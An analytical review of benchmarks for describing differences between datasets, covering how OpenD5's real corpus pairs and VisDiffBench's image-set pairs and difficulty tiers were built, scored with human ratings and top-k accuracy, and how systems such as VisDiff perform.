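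In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) instructed a Gemini 2.5 model to adopt one of 36 personas and compared its answers with those of the same model without the instruction. For each of 35 groups of prompts, a language model read about 20 pairs of answers and wrote one description of the difference. On average, 65% of the descriptions matched the persona. Every run had at least one match, but that standard is easy to meet with 35 attempts. The misses typically described related but less specific traits, which SynD5's lenient standard would probably accept. This test has no distractor, because both versions of the model answered the same prompts. The researchers also chose personas that show up clearly in writing.

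Distractors were still a serious problem for the mostly 2024 models tested in HypoBench. In its simplest tasks, a single feature, such as a student's maths grade, decides the outcome. A version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning discovered 93.8% of these rules, but only 38.3% once Liu and colleagues added irrelevant features such as extracurricular activities. GPT-4o-mini fell from 75.0% to 41.7%. These distractors should be easier to handle than SynD5's, since they have no connection to the outcome and accurately measuring how much each feature differs between outcomes would rule them out.

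A third study, *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026), planted differences by training models instead of instructing them. It compared two fine-tuned models with their originals on ordinary user prompts. One had learned to give risky financial advice, and a method based on language models correctly reported that it gave harmful advice, even though this description applied to only 3.4% of the test prompts. The other had learned to assume that its user was female. The method missed this difference and instead reported shorter, less detailed answers, which were a real side effect of the training. The researchers then found that the model had not stated its assumption in any of the answers, so the method could not have detected it from the text.

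## OpenD5: 675 real corpus pairs without reference answers

The source of the texts in each OpenD5 pair is known, but the correct description of how they differ is not. In one pair, set A holds airline reviews by first-class passengers and set B holds reviews by economy passengers. Without a reference answer, a judge has nothing to compare a system's description with, so top-k accuracy, the usual score on benchmarks with known answers, can't be calculated. That score takes the best match among a system's first k descriptions for each pair and averages it over all pairs. Zhong and colleagues instead had people rate the descriptions that their system returned.

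The few exceptions include some riddles, such as a set of words that contain the letter T paired with a set of words that don't. Another pair compares news headlines from 2020 with headlines from 2019, and anyone would expect the 2020 headlines to mention Covid more.

### What the collection contains

Two of the authors looked for problems in survey papers, university courses, ten years of computational linguistics proceedings and the data-sharing site Kaggle. The texts come from nearly 60 datasets and took nine months to collect and prepare.

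| Field | Problems | Example of set A | Example of set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 87 | Descriptions of successful startups | Descriptions of failed startups |
| Social sciences | 278 | Lies told in games of Diplomacy | Honest statements from the same games |
| Humanities | 169 | Drake's lyrics | Kanye West's lyrics |
| Health | 10 | Notes on patients with pneumonia | Notes on patients without it |
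| Machine learning | 131 | Inputs that one model gets right | Inputs that it gets wrong |

Each set has about 17,000 texts on average, compared with ten in SynD5. At that size, the 675 pairs contain about 23 million texts, counting repeats, but only 4.4 million are distinct. The average text must therefore appear in about five sets, so the 675 problems are not fully independent.

Every problem has a written goal that describes the original dataset, how the two sets were made, who the user is and which property the user wants to understand. The researchers also split each set into an exploration half, the only part the system works with, and a validation half, on which evaluators check the system's descriptions. A description that fits only chance patterns in the exploration half should then fail on the validation half.

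Because the data is real, some problems may have no good answer. For example, one problem compares the top headlines from days when the stock market rose with those from days when it fell, and the two sets may not differ consistently. Some texts are also grouped using guesses. For reviews of male and female lecturers, software inferred each lecturer's gender from their first name, and the researchers then removed reviews containing pronouns of the opposite sex. This removal would partly explain a finding that reviews of women contain "she" more often.

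### The machine-learning problems

About a fifth of the problems concern machine learning, and these are the most relevant to an auditor. Some involve a distribution shift, such as the one between MNLI and SNLI, two datasets about whether one sentence follows from another. The system reported that the premises in SNLI more often involve "physical activity, such as walking, playing, climbing, or biking", with a gap of 0.13. This makes sense because SNLI's premises are image captions.

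Other problems involve finding spurious correlations. One uses pairs of questions from Quora that people had labelled as paraphrases or not. OpenD5 splits up the pairs, then puts individual questions from paraphrase pairs in set A and those from non-paraphrase pairs in set B. A question can't be a paraphrase on its own, so any difference between these sets is a shortcut that a classifier could learn. Further problems compare the outputs of two language models, or one cluster of texts with everything outside it.

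The error-analysis problems compare two models by their disagreements. For one problem, Zhong and colleagues trained a model on MNLI and another on SNLI. Set A held the MNLI examples that only the MNLI-trained model got right, and set B held those that only the SNLI-trained model got right. This design leaves out the examples both models got wrong, so it can reveal relative weaknesses but not shared ones.

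The system reported that texts in set B more often have "an informal tone, such as slang or colloquial speech". Zhong and colleagues suggest that MNLI covers more genres and so includes more informal language, which would help the model trained on it. But set B contains the examples that this model got wrong, so their explanation contradicts the finding. Either they mixed up the two sets or their explanation is wrong, and a developer choosing a model for informal text would get opposite advice in the two cases.

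The difference in crowdworkers' ratings is also small, at 0.08. The reported p-value implies a standard error of about 0.03, so the true difference could plausibly be from 0.02 to 0.14.

A second error analysis is more convincing. It compared Curie, a version of GPT-3, with Tk-Instruct on the task of deciding whether a statement supports or undermines a claim, using only statements that undermine the claim. The statements that only Curie got wrong used "language that is positive or uplifting" more often, with a gap of 0.12. Curie may have treated "undermining" as a word for negative sentiment, which would lead it to misclassify objections worded positively.

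### Rating validity and relevance

Three crowdworkers rate each text for validity as "certainly yes" (1), "likely yes" (0.75), "neutral" (0.5), "likely no" (0.25), "certainly no" (0) or "confusing". A "confusing" rating counts as two scores of 0.5, to pull the average towards the middle. For example, ratings of "certainly yes", "likely yes" and "confusing" average (1 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.5)/4 ≈ 0.69.

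Rating every text would cost too much, so the researchers rated a random sample from the validation half. They then ran a one-sided t-test, whose p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the true gap were zero. A small p-value is evidence that the description is more true of A than of B, but not that the difference is large.

Because the ratings measure certainty, a gap of 0.12 doesn't necessarily mean the description is true of 12% more texts in A. Suppose the crowdworkers answered "likely no" for every text in A and "certainly no" for every text in B. The gap would be 0.25 even though nobody thought the description was true of any text. To try to prevent one cause of such gaps, the instructions warned workers not to accept "mentions that the breakfast is good" for a review that only praises the flight.

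Evaluators rate each description's relevance as 2, 1 or 0. If the goal is to understand the writing style of good essays, "write in first person" scores 2. "Use the word 'I'" scores 1, because it is only a clue to the style, and "argue for abortion" scores 0. Evaluators assume the description is true, so a false one can still score 2.

### Does the goal help?

Stating the goal had already helped on SynD5, where the right answer is planted. To test whether it also helps on real problems, Zhong and colleagues took 100 OpenD5 problems with different goals. For each, they drew two candidate descriptions that text-davinci-003 had written with the goal and two that it had written without it. Three authors rated all 400 descriptions without knowing which had been written with the goal.

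| Candidates | Rated 2 | Rated 1 | Rated 0 | Mean relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the goal | 79% | 9% | 12% | 1.68 |
| Without the goal | 52% | 16% | 32% | 1.20 |

The researchers say that using the goal produces relevant candidates 31% more often. This is a relative increase, roughly the ratio of 88% to 68%, which is a rise of about 20 percentage points.

The raters agreed moderately, with a kappa of 0.56 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But each of the three authors gave higher ratings to the candidates written with the goal, and the difference was far too large to be due to chance.

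Outside raters found an effect in the same direction, but it was smaller, and its size depended heavily on who was judging. Crowdworkers gave averages of 1.56 and 1.44, and GPT-4 gave 1.49 and 1.12. The crowdworkers' ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.10 with the authors' ratings, compared with 0.45 for GPT-4's (a rank correlation is 1 when two raters put everything in the same order).

The experiment also doesn't show that the model used the texts better. The version without the goal left out the whole block of instructions, including the description of where the texts came from. A model given that description could guess plausible differences between, say, first-class and economy reviews before reading any. But the authors also rated novelty, meaning how hard a description would be to think of without seeing the texts. Including the goal raised average novelty from 0.97 to 1.24 out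 of 2, so the extra relevance did not come only from obvious guesses.

### From 3,296 descriptions to 13

In the main run, the proposer wrote 60 candidates per problem about what is more common in A, then did the same for B. The prompts included example descriptions that GPT-3 had written and the authors had selected, so the system had some human help. The ranker, Flan-T5 fine-tuned on 3,138 description-text pairs rated by crowdworkers, then estimated each candidate's gap on the exploration half. The system kept only candidates whose estimated gap had a p-value of at most 0.001.

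This left 3,296 descriptions, or about five per problem. The threshold is less strict than it sounds, because each half has about 8,500 texts, enough for even a gap of 0.03 to usually pass. The test also guards only against chance, so adding more texts won't correct the error if the ranker consistently misapplies a description.

The researchers could not afford to have people check all 3,296 descriptions, so they chose 21 by hand. They wanted descriptions that were fully relevant, showed typical uses, needed no expert knowledge to judge and seemed likely to reach a small p-value with fewer than 200 texts. Checking the 21 cost about $1,500. At that rate, checking all of them would have cost about $235,000.

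Thirteen of the 21 passed and eight failed, even though the researchers had chosen descriptions that looked likely to pass. Because of that selection, the 62% pass rate can't be taken as the success rate for the full 3,296.

The researchers chose which findings to keep using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings, here to 10%. It sorts the 21 p-values from smallest to largest, compares the k-th with a threshold of 0.10 × k/21, and keeps every finding up to the last one whose p-value is below its threshold. The thirteenth p-value is 0.0703, which is above its threshold of 0.10 × 13/21 = 0.062 and just above the paper's 7% cut-off. The standard procedure would therefore keep only 12 findings and drop the one about disasters and crimes in the table below.

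| Where the description is more often true | Description (some shortened) | Gap from crowdworkers | Ranker's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama's speeches on immigrants, compared with Trump's | Argues for fair and just treatment | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Trump's speeches on immigrants, compared with Obama's | Refers to illegal immigrants as criminals | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Examples only the SNLI-trained model got right | Has an informal tone | 0.08 | 0.24 |
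| Reviews of Air Canada's low-cost airline, compared with Air Canada | Mentions lack of legroom | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Women's happy moments, compared with men's | Mentions children or family | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Statements only Curie got wrong | Uses positive or uplifting language | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Lyrics from the 1980s, compared with the 1970s | References violence or aggression | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| SNLI premises, compared with MNLI | Involves physical activity | 0.13 | 0.37 |
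| Tweets by bots, compared with people | Contains business or finance keywords | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| Headlines from 2010, compared with 2014 | Mentions disasters and crimes | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Headlines from 2020, compared with 2019 | Discusses coronavirus | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| A cluster of Wikipedia texts | References pop culture | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| A cluster of poems | Uses vivid imagery and metaphors | 0.09 | 0.45 |

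The first five rows are the examples that Zhong and colleagues discuss in the body of the paper. Their gaps run from 0.08 to 0.16, while the ranker had estimated 0.11 to 0.38. The ranker's estimate is higher than the gap in all 13 rows, and about two and a half times as high on average. Some of this difference is expected, because the researchers picked descriptions partly for their high estimates, and descriptions chosen this way tend to score lower on new texts. The ranker also seems to score more generously than people do. Its proportional error was largest on vivid imagery, which is a matter of taste, but almost as large on finance keywords, which should be easy to recognise.

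The ranker is better at ordering descriptions than at estimating the size of their gaps. The rank correlation between its estimates and the crowdworkers' gaps is 0.71 across the 13 descriptions. This is encouraging, but with only 13 points the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9, and the calculation leaves out the eight descriptions that failed. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues report on their code page that the ranker's correlation with human ratings on single texts is 0.765, up from 0.664 before fine-tuning.

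In a further experiment, the researchers trained Flan-T5 on its own estimates. They made 30,000 small problems from OpenD5 texts, had the model write eight descriptions for each, and trained it to produce the one it had scored highest. The model's estimate of the average gap rose from 0.22 to 0.37, but the gap measured by crowdworkers rose only from 0.07 to 0.10, so most of the apparent improvement was only in the model's own scores.

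### What the ratings leave out

A system gets no extra credit for validity or relevance by finding several different things. The system sometimes returned near-duplicates, so the 3,296 descriptions contain fewer separate findings than that. For airline reviews, it reported complaints about rude staff twice in slightly different words, and each version could earn full marks.

The ratings don't show how many differences a system missed either, but a small side experiment gives some idea. The researchers wrote their own descriptions for clusters of Wikipedia texts and compared them with GPT-3's. In about a third of cases, the researchers found a valid difference that GPT-3 had missed, and in nearly every case GPT-3 found one that they had missed. This was a preliminary test with an older model, but it suggests that neither people nor the system would have produced a complete answer key alone.

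Many of the problems need expert judges. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a report of drug use, where only someone with medical training can reliably judge whether the text "mentions psychedelics, such as LSD and shrooms". They excluded such descriptions from the 21 in the human check, so the check provides little evidence about the medical and legal problems. They also had to guess what specialists would want to know when they chose the goals, because their own expertise was mostly in machine learning.

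The cause of a difference can also be unclear. Women's happy moments mention family more often than men's, but this may be because women mention people of all kinds more often. Part of the gap could come from the rating, if crowdworkers who associate women with family are more likely to see family in an ambiguous text.

For problems about model errors, an experiment can often show whether a description is correct. In *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026) used language models to describe how hard test questions differ from easy ones, estimating difficulty from the answers of thousands of models. They then edited questions to change only the property in a description, and found that the measured difficulty could shift in the expected direction. The same approach would work for the models trained on MNLI and SNLI. Someone could rewrite informal sentences in a formal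 tone and rerun both models to see which improves. This would also show whether the finding or its explanation was the wrong way round.

### Later use

No later paper appears to have scored a system on OpenD5, probably in part because human ratings are expensive and there is no single accuracy figure to compare. The repository page by Zhong, Zhang and colleagues still offers the 675 problems, an extension with 37 more and instructions for adding others.

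Researchers working on closely related tasks made their own tests instead. Wang and colleagues used the D5 system to describe clusters that other methods had found, but assembled 12 new open-ended problems for their evaluation. In *Explaining Datasets in Words*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether their method could recover the known topics of five labelled datasets. They checked both the wording of each description and how well it picked out the right texts. "Music", for instance, was the closest match for the topic "artist", but the texts it picked out overlapped poorly with those labelled "artist".

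OpenD5's scoring method has remained in use more than its collection of corpus pairs. Pope and colleagues also keep half of their data for validation, use a one-sided test and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, with a stricter limit of 5%. Jiang and colleagues measure the gap with a language model that answers yes or no for each text, which removes most of the cost. They count any gap above 0.01 as valid, a low threshold that most of OpenD5's 13 findings would exceed many times over.

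Kempf and colleagues object to using the gap alone because it combines how common a behaviour is with how reliably it distinguishes the two sides. They compare two models' answers to the same prompts and report two numbers. Frequency f is the share of prompts where the described behaviour distinguishes the answers, and accuracy a is the share of those prompts where it points to the right model. The gap is f × (2a − 1). Their finding about harmful advice had a frequency of 3.4% and an accuracy of 100%, so its gap was 0.034. A behaviour that distinguished every pair of answers but pointed to the right model only 51.7% of the time would have the same gap.

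OpenD5's gaps are ambiguous in a similar way. Even if every rating were a plain yes or no, a gap of 0.08 could mean that a description is true of 8% of set A and none of set B, or of 54% of A and 46% of B. The first would give a developer a small group of texts to examine, but the second would do little to narrow the search. The D5 paper gives only the difference between the two averages, so a reader can't tell which kind each of the 13 findings is.

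## VisDiffBench: how the image pairs and difficulty tiers were made

Unlike OpenD5, VisDiffBench has a reference description for every pair. The 187 pairs that Dunlap and colleagues put together come from three places:

| Part | Pairs | Images per set | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 14 | 500 | One kind of artwork or model, such as origami | Ordinary ImageNet photographs |
| ImageNet* | 23 | 500 | Generated images with one added feature, such as fog | ImageNet images without it |
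| PairedImageSets | 150 | 100 | Results of one web search | Results of a similar web search |

### An earlier test on MetaShift

A year earlier, *GSCLIP* (Zhu, Liang and Zou, 2022) had tested a similar system on pairs of image sets from MetaShift, a collection that Liang and Zou (2022) introduced to test how well classifiers cope with unfamiliar contexts. MetaShift reuses about 113,000 photographs in which people had already labelled the objects. For each class of object, such as dogs, Liang and Zou made one set for every label that appears alongside it, such as "dog with grass" and "dog with frisbee", and dropped the smallest sets. The result was 12,868 sets of about 200 images each, across 410 classes.

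Zhu and colleagues drew 100 random pairs in which both sets had the same main object. Their system filled templates with MetaShift's own labels ("a photo of a cat with grass"), which gave an average of 66 candidates per object, and ranked them with CLIP. This made the test closer to multiple choice than to writing a description. An answer was right if it contained the label of either set, so the system did not have to work out which set had the grass. The top answer was right for 30% of pairs, and at least one of the top five was right for 63%, well above the 3% and 15% or so expected from picking candidates at random.

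Dunlap and colleagues considered this evaluation too limited and found "a significant amount of noise" in MetaShift. They don't describe the noise, but overlap between the sets is a likely source. A photograph of a dog catching a frisbee on a lawn belongs to both of the dog sets above. If 70% of the frisbee photographs also showed grass, "dogs on grass" would have a gap of only 0.3, even if every label were accurate.

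The noise doesn't explain all of the low score, though. When Flora and colleagues restricted their own system to the same kind of label list, it scored 46% with its top answer and 72% with its top five on a random sample of 100 pairs.

### The 37 ImageNet pairs

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs labelled by class. ImageNet-R contains renditions of 200 of those classes in 14 categories, such as cartoons, tattoos and sculptures. For each category, Dunlap and colleagues took 500 images as set A and 500 ordinary photographs from the same 200 classes as set B. Using the same classes keeps the subjects similar, so style should be the main difference.

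ImageNet* contains synthetic versions of ImageNet images. An image generator first learns to represent an object, then draws it under a stated condition, such as "at dusk" or "in the snow". The 23 conditions cover weather, colours, places, lighting and a few artistic styles.

The category name serves as the reference description, but some of the names are poor answers. "Deviantart" is a website where artists post their work, so it describes the images' source. "Person and a" is a fragment of a prompt. "Art" is so broad that it also covers the separate categories "painting", "sketch" and "cartoon".

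The ImageNet* pairs may contain a second difference. According to the body of the paper, set B holds original ImageNet images. If so, every image in A is computer-generated and every image in B is real, and a system that reported this would be right but get no credit. In the appendix, however, set B is labelled "base", which could mean images generated with no added condition, in which case both sets would be computer-generated.

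In most of these 37 pairs, set A has something that set B lacks. In real comparisons, each set often has properties of its own, as with cats and dogs. Dunlap and colleagues also wanted more than differences of style, so they made the other 150 pairs from scratch.

### Writing the pairs and collecting the images

To make PairedImageSets, Dunlap and colleagues first asked GPT-4 for pairs of sentences that could be used as image searches. They explained the project and the three difficulty tiers, gave two example pairs for each tier, and requested 50 easy pairs, then 50 medium and 50 difficult ones. They also told GPT-4 to include only one difference per pair, which ruled out pairs like "Mountains in winter" and "Beaches in summer", where both the scene and the season change.

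| Tier | Instruction to GPT-4 | Term in the paper | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | "compare super class" | Apparent | Dogs or cats playing in a park; butterflies or bees on flowers; penguins or seals in the snow |
| Medium | "compare fine-grained class" | Fine-grained | SUVs or sedans on a road; ginger or tabby cats lying down; people dancing tango or waltz |
| Hard | "compare difficult, non-trivial differences" | Subtle | People practising yoga or meditating in the mountains; sushi with salmon or tuna; men wearing Rolex or Omega watches |

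(A superclass is a broad category, such as "dog", that contains narrower ones, such as "Labrador".)

The instructions for the first two tiers concern how closely related two things are. The instruction for the third specifies only difficulty, so GPT-4 had to predict what would be difficult for a system without any information about that system.

The researchers then adjusted the tiers by hand. The full list of pairs in the appendix shows at least one change. Their prompt gave Bengal and Siamese cats as an example of a difficult pair, but the list puts them under medium. Each tier still has exactly 50 pairs, so the researchers must have moved or added another pair to the hard tier.

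Finally, they searched for each sentence on Bing and kept the top 100 images. (The prompt had told GPT-4 that they would use Google.) They don't mention removing images that didn't match the search.

Truetsch and colleagues followed most of this method for the web-search part of AD-Diff Bench, their 2026 benchmark of traffic images. It has 180 pairs in three tiers, again with the top 100 Bing images per set. But they wrote the list of differences themselves, and they looked through the results to discard pairs that did not show the intended difference or that prominently showed another one.

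### Checking the tiers against the list

The one-difference rule fails most often in the easy tier. Eight of the 50 easy pairs plainly change two things:

- Boats in a marina and cars in a parking lot
- Trains on tracks and buses on roads
- Pots on a stove and plates on a table
- Stars in the night sky and clouds in the day sky
- Men playing basketball and women playing volleyball
- Ice cream in a cone and juice in a glass
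- Towers in a city and houses in a suburb
- Chocolates in a box and candies in a jar

Three more pairs are debatable. Snow-covered mountains and desert sand dunes are close to the example that the prompt ruled out. Shopping in a mall and dining in a restaurant differ in both activity and place. So do children playing soccer and children swimming in a pool, a pair the researchers wrote themselves as an example for GPT-4.

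A second difference makes a pair easier to tell apart, but it also makes answers harder to score. A system that answers "male athletes" for the basketball pair names a real, intended difference but gives only half of the reference description. The medium tier has a few such pairs too, including wild horses on American plains and wild zebras in African savannahs.

The boundary between easy and medium is also loose. Tulips and roses, two kinds of flower, are an easy pair, but SUVs and sedans, two kinds of car, are a medium one. Mushrooms and ferns are also in the medium tier, although they are much less closely related than tulips and roses. Cups of tea and coffee are an easy pair, although a photograph of dark tea can look a lot like one of black coffee.

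The hard tier is the most mixed. Several of its pairs look easy to anyone who can see the pictures:

- Men wearing fedoras and men wearing baseball caps
- Women wearing ankle boots and women wearing knee-high boots
- Vinyl records and CDs in a store
- Bonsai trees and cacti in pots
- Butterflies with spotted wings and butterflies with striped wings
- Oak trees in summer and oak trees in autumn
- Basketball players attempting free throws and slam dunks
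- Men wearing round glasses and men wearing square glasses

The last of these is particularly hard to justify, because round and square dinner plates are in the medium tier. Glasses take up less of a picture than plates, but the difference in shape is the same.

In other hard pairs, the two things named may look the same. A diesel truck and an electric truck can have the same body. An orchestra playing Baroque music can look like one playing Classical music, and a glass of Merlot looks like a glass of Cabernet Sauvignon. Classic and alternative rock bands differ mainly in how they sound. A fiddle is a violin, so "people playing classical violin" and "people playing fiddle" can differ only in the music and its setting.

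In three hard pairs, the reference description is true of both sets. Classical guitars are a type of acoustic guitar, so "acoustic guitars being played" fits set B as well as set A. The same problem affects the pair of suits and tuxedos and the pair of hardcover and leather-bound books, since leather-bound books nearly always have hard covers. Taken literally, these descriptions have a gap near 0. An accurate answer would name something set A has and set B lacks, such as steel strings, and its score would depend on how the judge interpreted the reference.

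The tiers seem to be in the right order on average. The accuracy of VisDiff's top description falls from 0.88 on easy pairs to 0.61 on hard ones, and *ImageSet2Text* (2025) reports a similar fall, from 0.90 to 0.66, for a system that describes each set separately before comparing them. An average over 50 pairs can fall like this even if many individual pairs are in the wrong tier.

A few results suggest that the difficulty tiers don't always match how well CLIP can separate the two sets. Dunlap and colleagues show two pairs per tier on which VisDiff succeeded, with the AUROC of its top description, which measures how well CLIP could separate the sets using that description. The AUROC was 0.89 for skiers and snowboarders (easy), 0.98 for tango and waltz (medium), and 0.90 for cyclists in a time trial and in a mountain stage (hard). These are selected examples, and the numbers depend on the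 wording of each description.

### Three reasons why a pair can be hard

Flora and colleagues say the tiers measure how subtle the difference is. This fits one of their examples, lace and satin wedding dresses, but a system might also fail for other reasons.

Some of the differences are hard to see. Salmon and tuna on sushi differ slightly in colour and texture, and matte and glossy lipstick differ in how they reflect light. A system with detailed knowledge of fish could still fail if its captions only mention "sushi". In the cupcake pair, the planted difference was buttercream versus fondant icing, and Dunlap and colleagues say VisDiff missed it because the captions were too generic. Its top description, "cupcakes with coffee frosting", got half credit.

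Other differences are visible but need specialist knowledge to name. Anyone can see that the Sun Salutation and the Tree Pose are different, but stating the difference as the reference does requires some familiarity with yoga. Cities with Gothic and Modernist architecture are a similar case, and Dunlap and colleagues say models can do better than people on this pair. They give Rolex and Omega watches as an example of a pair that needs world knowledge, although the difference is probably also hard to see, since the brand name takes up very little of a photograph of a man.

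The third reason is that the search may return the wrong images. Truetsch and colleagues found that their own web-search sets contained images that fit neither description, which they attributed to the limits of search engines. The first pair in VisDiffBench's hard tier, sunrise and sunset over Santorini, is probably vulnerable to this. The two look much alike in a still photograph, so a search engine has to rely on the text people wrote next to the picture, which may be wrong. If many of the sunrise pictures show sunsets, the planted difference is weak, and improving the system can't fully make up for that.

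In the body of the paper, Dunlap and colleagues describe the sets as having "perfect purity", meaning that set A contains only what it should. In the appendix, they write that the web-search sets "inevitably include noise". Both statements can be true only if "perfect purity" means that nobody deliberately swapped images between the sets, not that every image matches its search.

Image searches can also make a pair too easy by returning images that have the answer written in them. In Flora and colleagues' check on VisDiffBench, their sparse autoencoder method returned "baroque" for the orchestras and "electrical" for the trucks, two pairs that look impossible to tell apart from the objects alone. The search results may well include concert posters, album covers and trucks with "electric" painted on the side. The method uses features from CLIP, which Dunlap and colleagues note is sensitive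 to writing in images, so that an apple labelled "iPod" can be misclassified as an iPod. VisDiff's success with poems in free verse and sonnet form is also easier to understand if some of the images have "free verse" printed on them.

So the planted difference in PairedImageSets is a difference between two searches. A system can recover the wording of a search from text, logos or typical settings without detecting the property that the search was meant to capture. Those clues do differ between the sets, so using them is fair in one sense, but success on the truck pair wouldn't show that a system can tell engines apart.

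Flora and colleagues call their analysis preliminary and present selected examples, so their findings need some caution too. They also looked for differences in both directions, while VisDiffBench only tests for what is more common in set A. Set A holds the diesel trucks, so "electrical" would be the wrong answer for that pair. The same goes for "checker" in the chess and checkers pair and "ww2" in the pair of uniforms from the two world wars.

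The tier labels don't show how much each of the three reasons contributes to the hard tier's lower scores. AD-Diff Bench comes closer to separating them, because one part uses images that people had already annotated in detail, which removes most of the retrieval noise. Some of the differences in that part are hard even for people to see, such as the difference between parked cars and stopped cars with a driver inside. Truetsch and colleagues got lower scores there than on web-search images, so clean sets can still be difficult. But the annotated images were also smaller and often blurred or dark, so the subtle differences aren't the only possible cause.

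### The human check

Dunlap and colleagues had three annotators examine each of the 187 pairs. The annotators first wrote down up to five differences, usually one or two. They then saw the reference description and answered three main questions about it.

| Question | Answered yes | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Is the reference description correct? | 96% | 93% |
| Is it the best description of the difference? | 93% | 87% |
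| Does it match one that you wrote? | 76% | 75% |

The first two figures are reassuring, but the annotators had already seen the reference description when they answered. Someone who looks at 100 pictures of trucks and reads that they are diesel trucks can easily agree. The annotators also may not have been able to verify every brand of watch or type of wine.

The third figure, 76%, is more informative because the annotators wrote their own descriptions before they saw the reference. In about a quarter of cases, a person who looked at both sets did not describe the planted difference. Dunlap and colleagues treat the figure as an indication of human performance on the task. The measure is generous in that any of an annotator's descriptions could match, and the annotators judged the matches themselves. But most of them wrote only one or two descriptions, while VisDiff proposes ten in each of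 three rounds.

The agreement figures are less informative than they seem, because chance could account for most of the agreement. If each annotator had rejected a random 7% of the reference descriptions as not the best, two annotators would have given the same answer 0.93² + 0.07² ≈ 87% of the time, which matches the reported figure. The same calculation gives 92% for the first question, against a reported 93%. For the third it gives 64%, against a reported 75%, so there the annotators did tend to miss the same pairs.

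Dunlap and colleagues don't specify whether agreement means the share of cases in which two annotators gave the same answer. If it does, the few objections to the reference descriptions were spread almost at random and would be of little use for finding the faulty pairs.

The results also combine all 187 pairs, including the 37 from ImageNet, without separate figures for each tier. They therefore don't show whether people find the hard pairs harder, or whether the reference descriptions are less reliable for those pairs. The researchers released the annotators' answers with the benchmark, so it may be possible to find out. Those answers could also serve as additional reference descriptions, giving a system credit for differences that people noticed but nobody had deliberately included.

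### What is missing

Most of the differences in VisDiffBench concern objects, styles and actions. Dunlap and colleagues say it lacks differences in object position, object size and image quality.

It is difficult to use a search engine to collect image sets that differ in the position of objects. When the researchers searched for a cat to the left of a dog, many of the results had the cat on the right. Size probably has a similar problem, because people rarely describe how much of a picture an object fills. A difference in image quality would be much easier to add, since someone could blur one of two similar sets without doing another search.

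VisDiffBench leaves out pairs that differ in the position of objects, which probably makes CLIP-based systems look better than they are. Dunlap and colleagues say that CLIP often ranks descriptions like "a plant to the left of the couch" too low because it is poor at judging location.

These kinds of difference come up in practice. The instructions to VisDiff's proposer give "low quality" and "cars from a side view" as examples of good answers. When Dunlap and colleagues used VisDiff to describe ImageNet photographs that CLIP classified correctly and a ResNet did not, one of the top descriptions was "close-ups of everyday objects", which concerns how large the object appears in the picture.

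## VisDiffBench: top-k accuracy and what systems score

On VisDiffBench, a system returns a ranked list of descriptions for each pair of image sets. A judge scores each description 1 if it fully matches the reference description, 0.5 if it partially matches and 0 if it doesn't match. Top-k accuracy, or Acc@k, is the highest score among the first k descriptions for each pair, averaged over all pairs. Dunlap and colleagues report it for k = 1 and k = 5.

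### What Acc@k rewards

Suppose, with invented marks, that a system returns five descriptions for each of three pairs:

| Pair | Marks in ranked order | Best of the first one | Best of the first five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | Acc@1 = 0.50 | Acc@5 = 0.83 |

Acc@k can't fall as k grows, because a longer list keeps every description in the shorter one. Wrong descriptions also don't lower the score. The third list has four of them, and it would score the same if all five descriptions were right. D3's best-of-five grading by hand had the same feature. But wrong descriptions make more work for an auditor without an answer key, since somebody has to check each one. A system could also raise its Acc@5 by making its five descriptions as different as possible, even if the typical description got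 worse.

Dunlap and colleagues instruct the judge to give a half mark (0.5) to a description that is more true of A than of B but is broader or narrower than the best answer. In their example, set A shows dogs in the snow and set B shows dogs next to cats. "Animals in the snow" gets half a mark because it is too broad, and "golden retrievers on a ski slope" because it is too narrow.

Because of the half marks, Acc@k is also not the share of pairs that a system solved, although both Dunlap and colleagues and Flora and colleagues describe it that way. VisDiff's Acc@1 on the 50 hard pairs is 0.61, which is 30.5 points out of 50. If that comes from a single run, it could be anything from 11 full marks and 39 half marks to 30 full marks and one half mark, so the top description was an exact match for between 22% and 60% of the hard pairs.

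### VisDiff and its rivals

VisDiff first uses BLIP-2, a vision-language model from early 2023, to write a short caption for each sampled image, such as "a person is riding a black horse in an arena". GPT-4 uses these captions to propose up to 30 candidate differences over three rounds. CLIP then turns every image and every candidate into a vector, and the matching score for an image and a candidate is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. VisDiff drops candidates whose scores don't differ significantly between the two sets and ranks the rest by AUROC.

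Dunlap and colleagues compared this design with two other proposers. The image-based proposer arranges the 40 sampled images in a grid of four rows of ten and shows it to a vision-language model, either LLaVA-1.5 or GPT-4V. The feature-based proposer averages BLIP-2's internal vectors for the images in each sample, subtracts one average from the other, and has BLIP-2's language model put the result into words.

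They also tried two other rankers. One has LLaVA-1.5 answer whether each image contains what the candidate describes, and the other has a language model, Vicuna-1.5, answer the same question about each image's caption. Because both models give yes-or-no answers, the rankers order candidates by estimated gap.

The table gives Acc@1 and then Acc@5, starting with the hard tier. The last column combines the 37 pairs from ImageNet-R and ImageNet*.

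| Proposer | Ranker | Hard | Medium | Easy | ImageNet pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on BLIP-2 captions (VisDiff) | CLIP | 0.61 / 0.80 | 0.75 / 0.86 | 0.88 / 0.99 | 0.78 / 0.96 |
| GPT-4V on images | CLIP | 0.57 / 0.74 | 0.75 / 0.87 | 0.95 / 1.00 | 0.86 / 0.92 |
| LLaVA-1.5 on images | CLIP | 0.28 / 0.43 | 0.39 / 0.49 | 0.71 / 0.81 | 0.27 / 0.39 |
| BLIP-2 features | CLIP | 0.12 / 0.23 | 0.13 / 0.33 | 0.48 / 0.69 | 0.68 / 0.85 |
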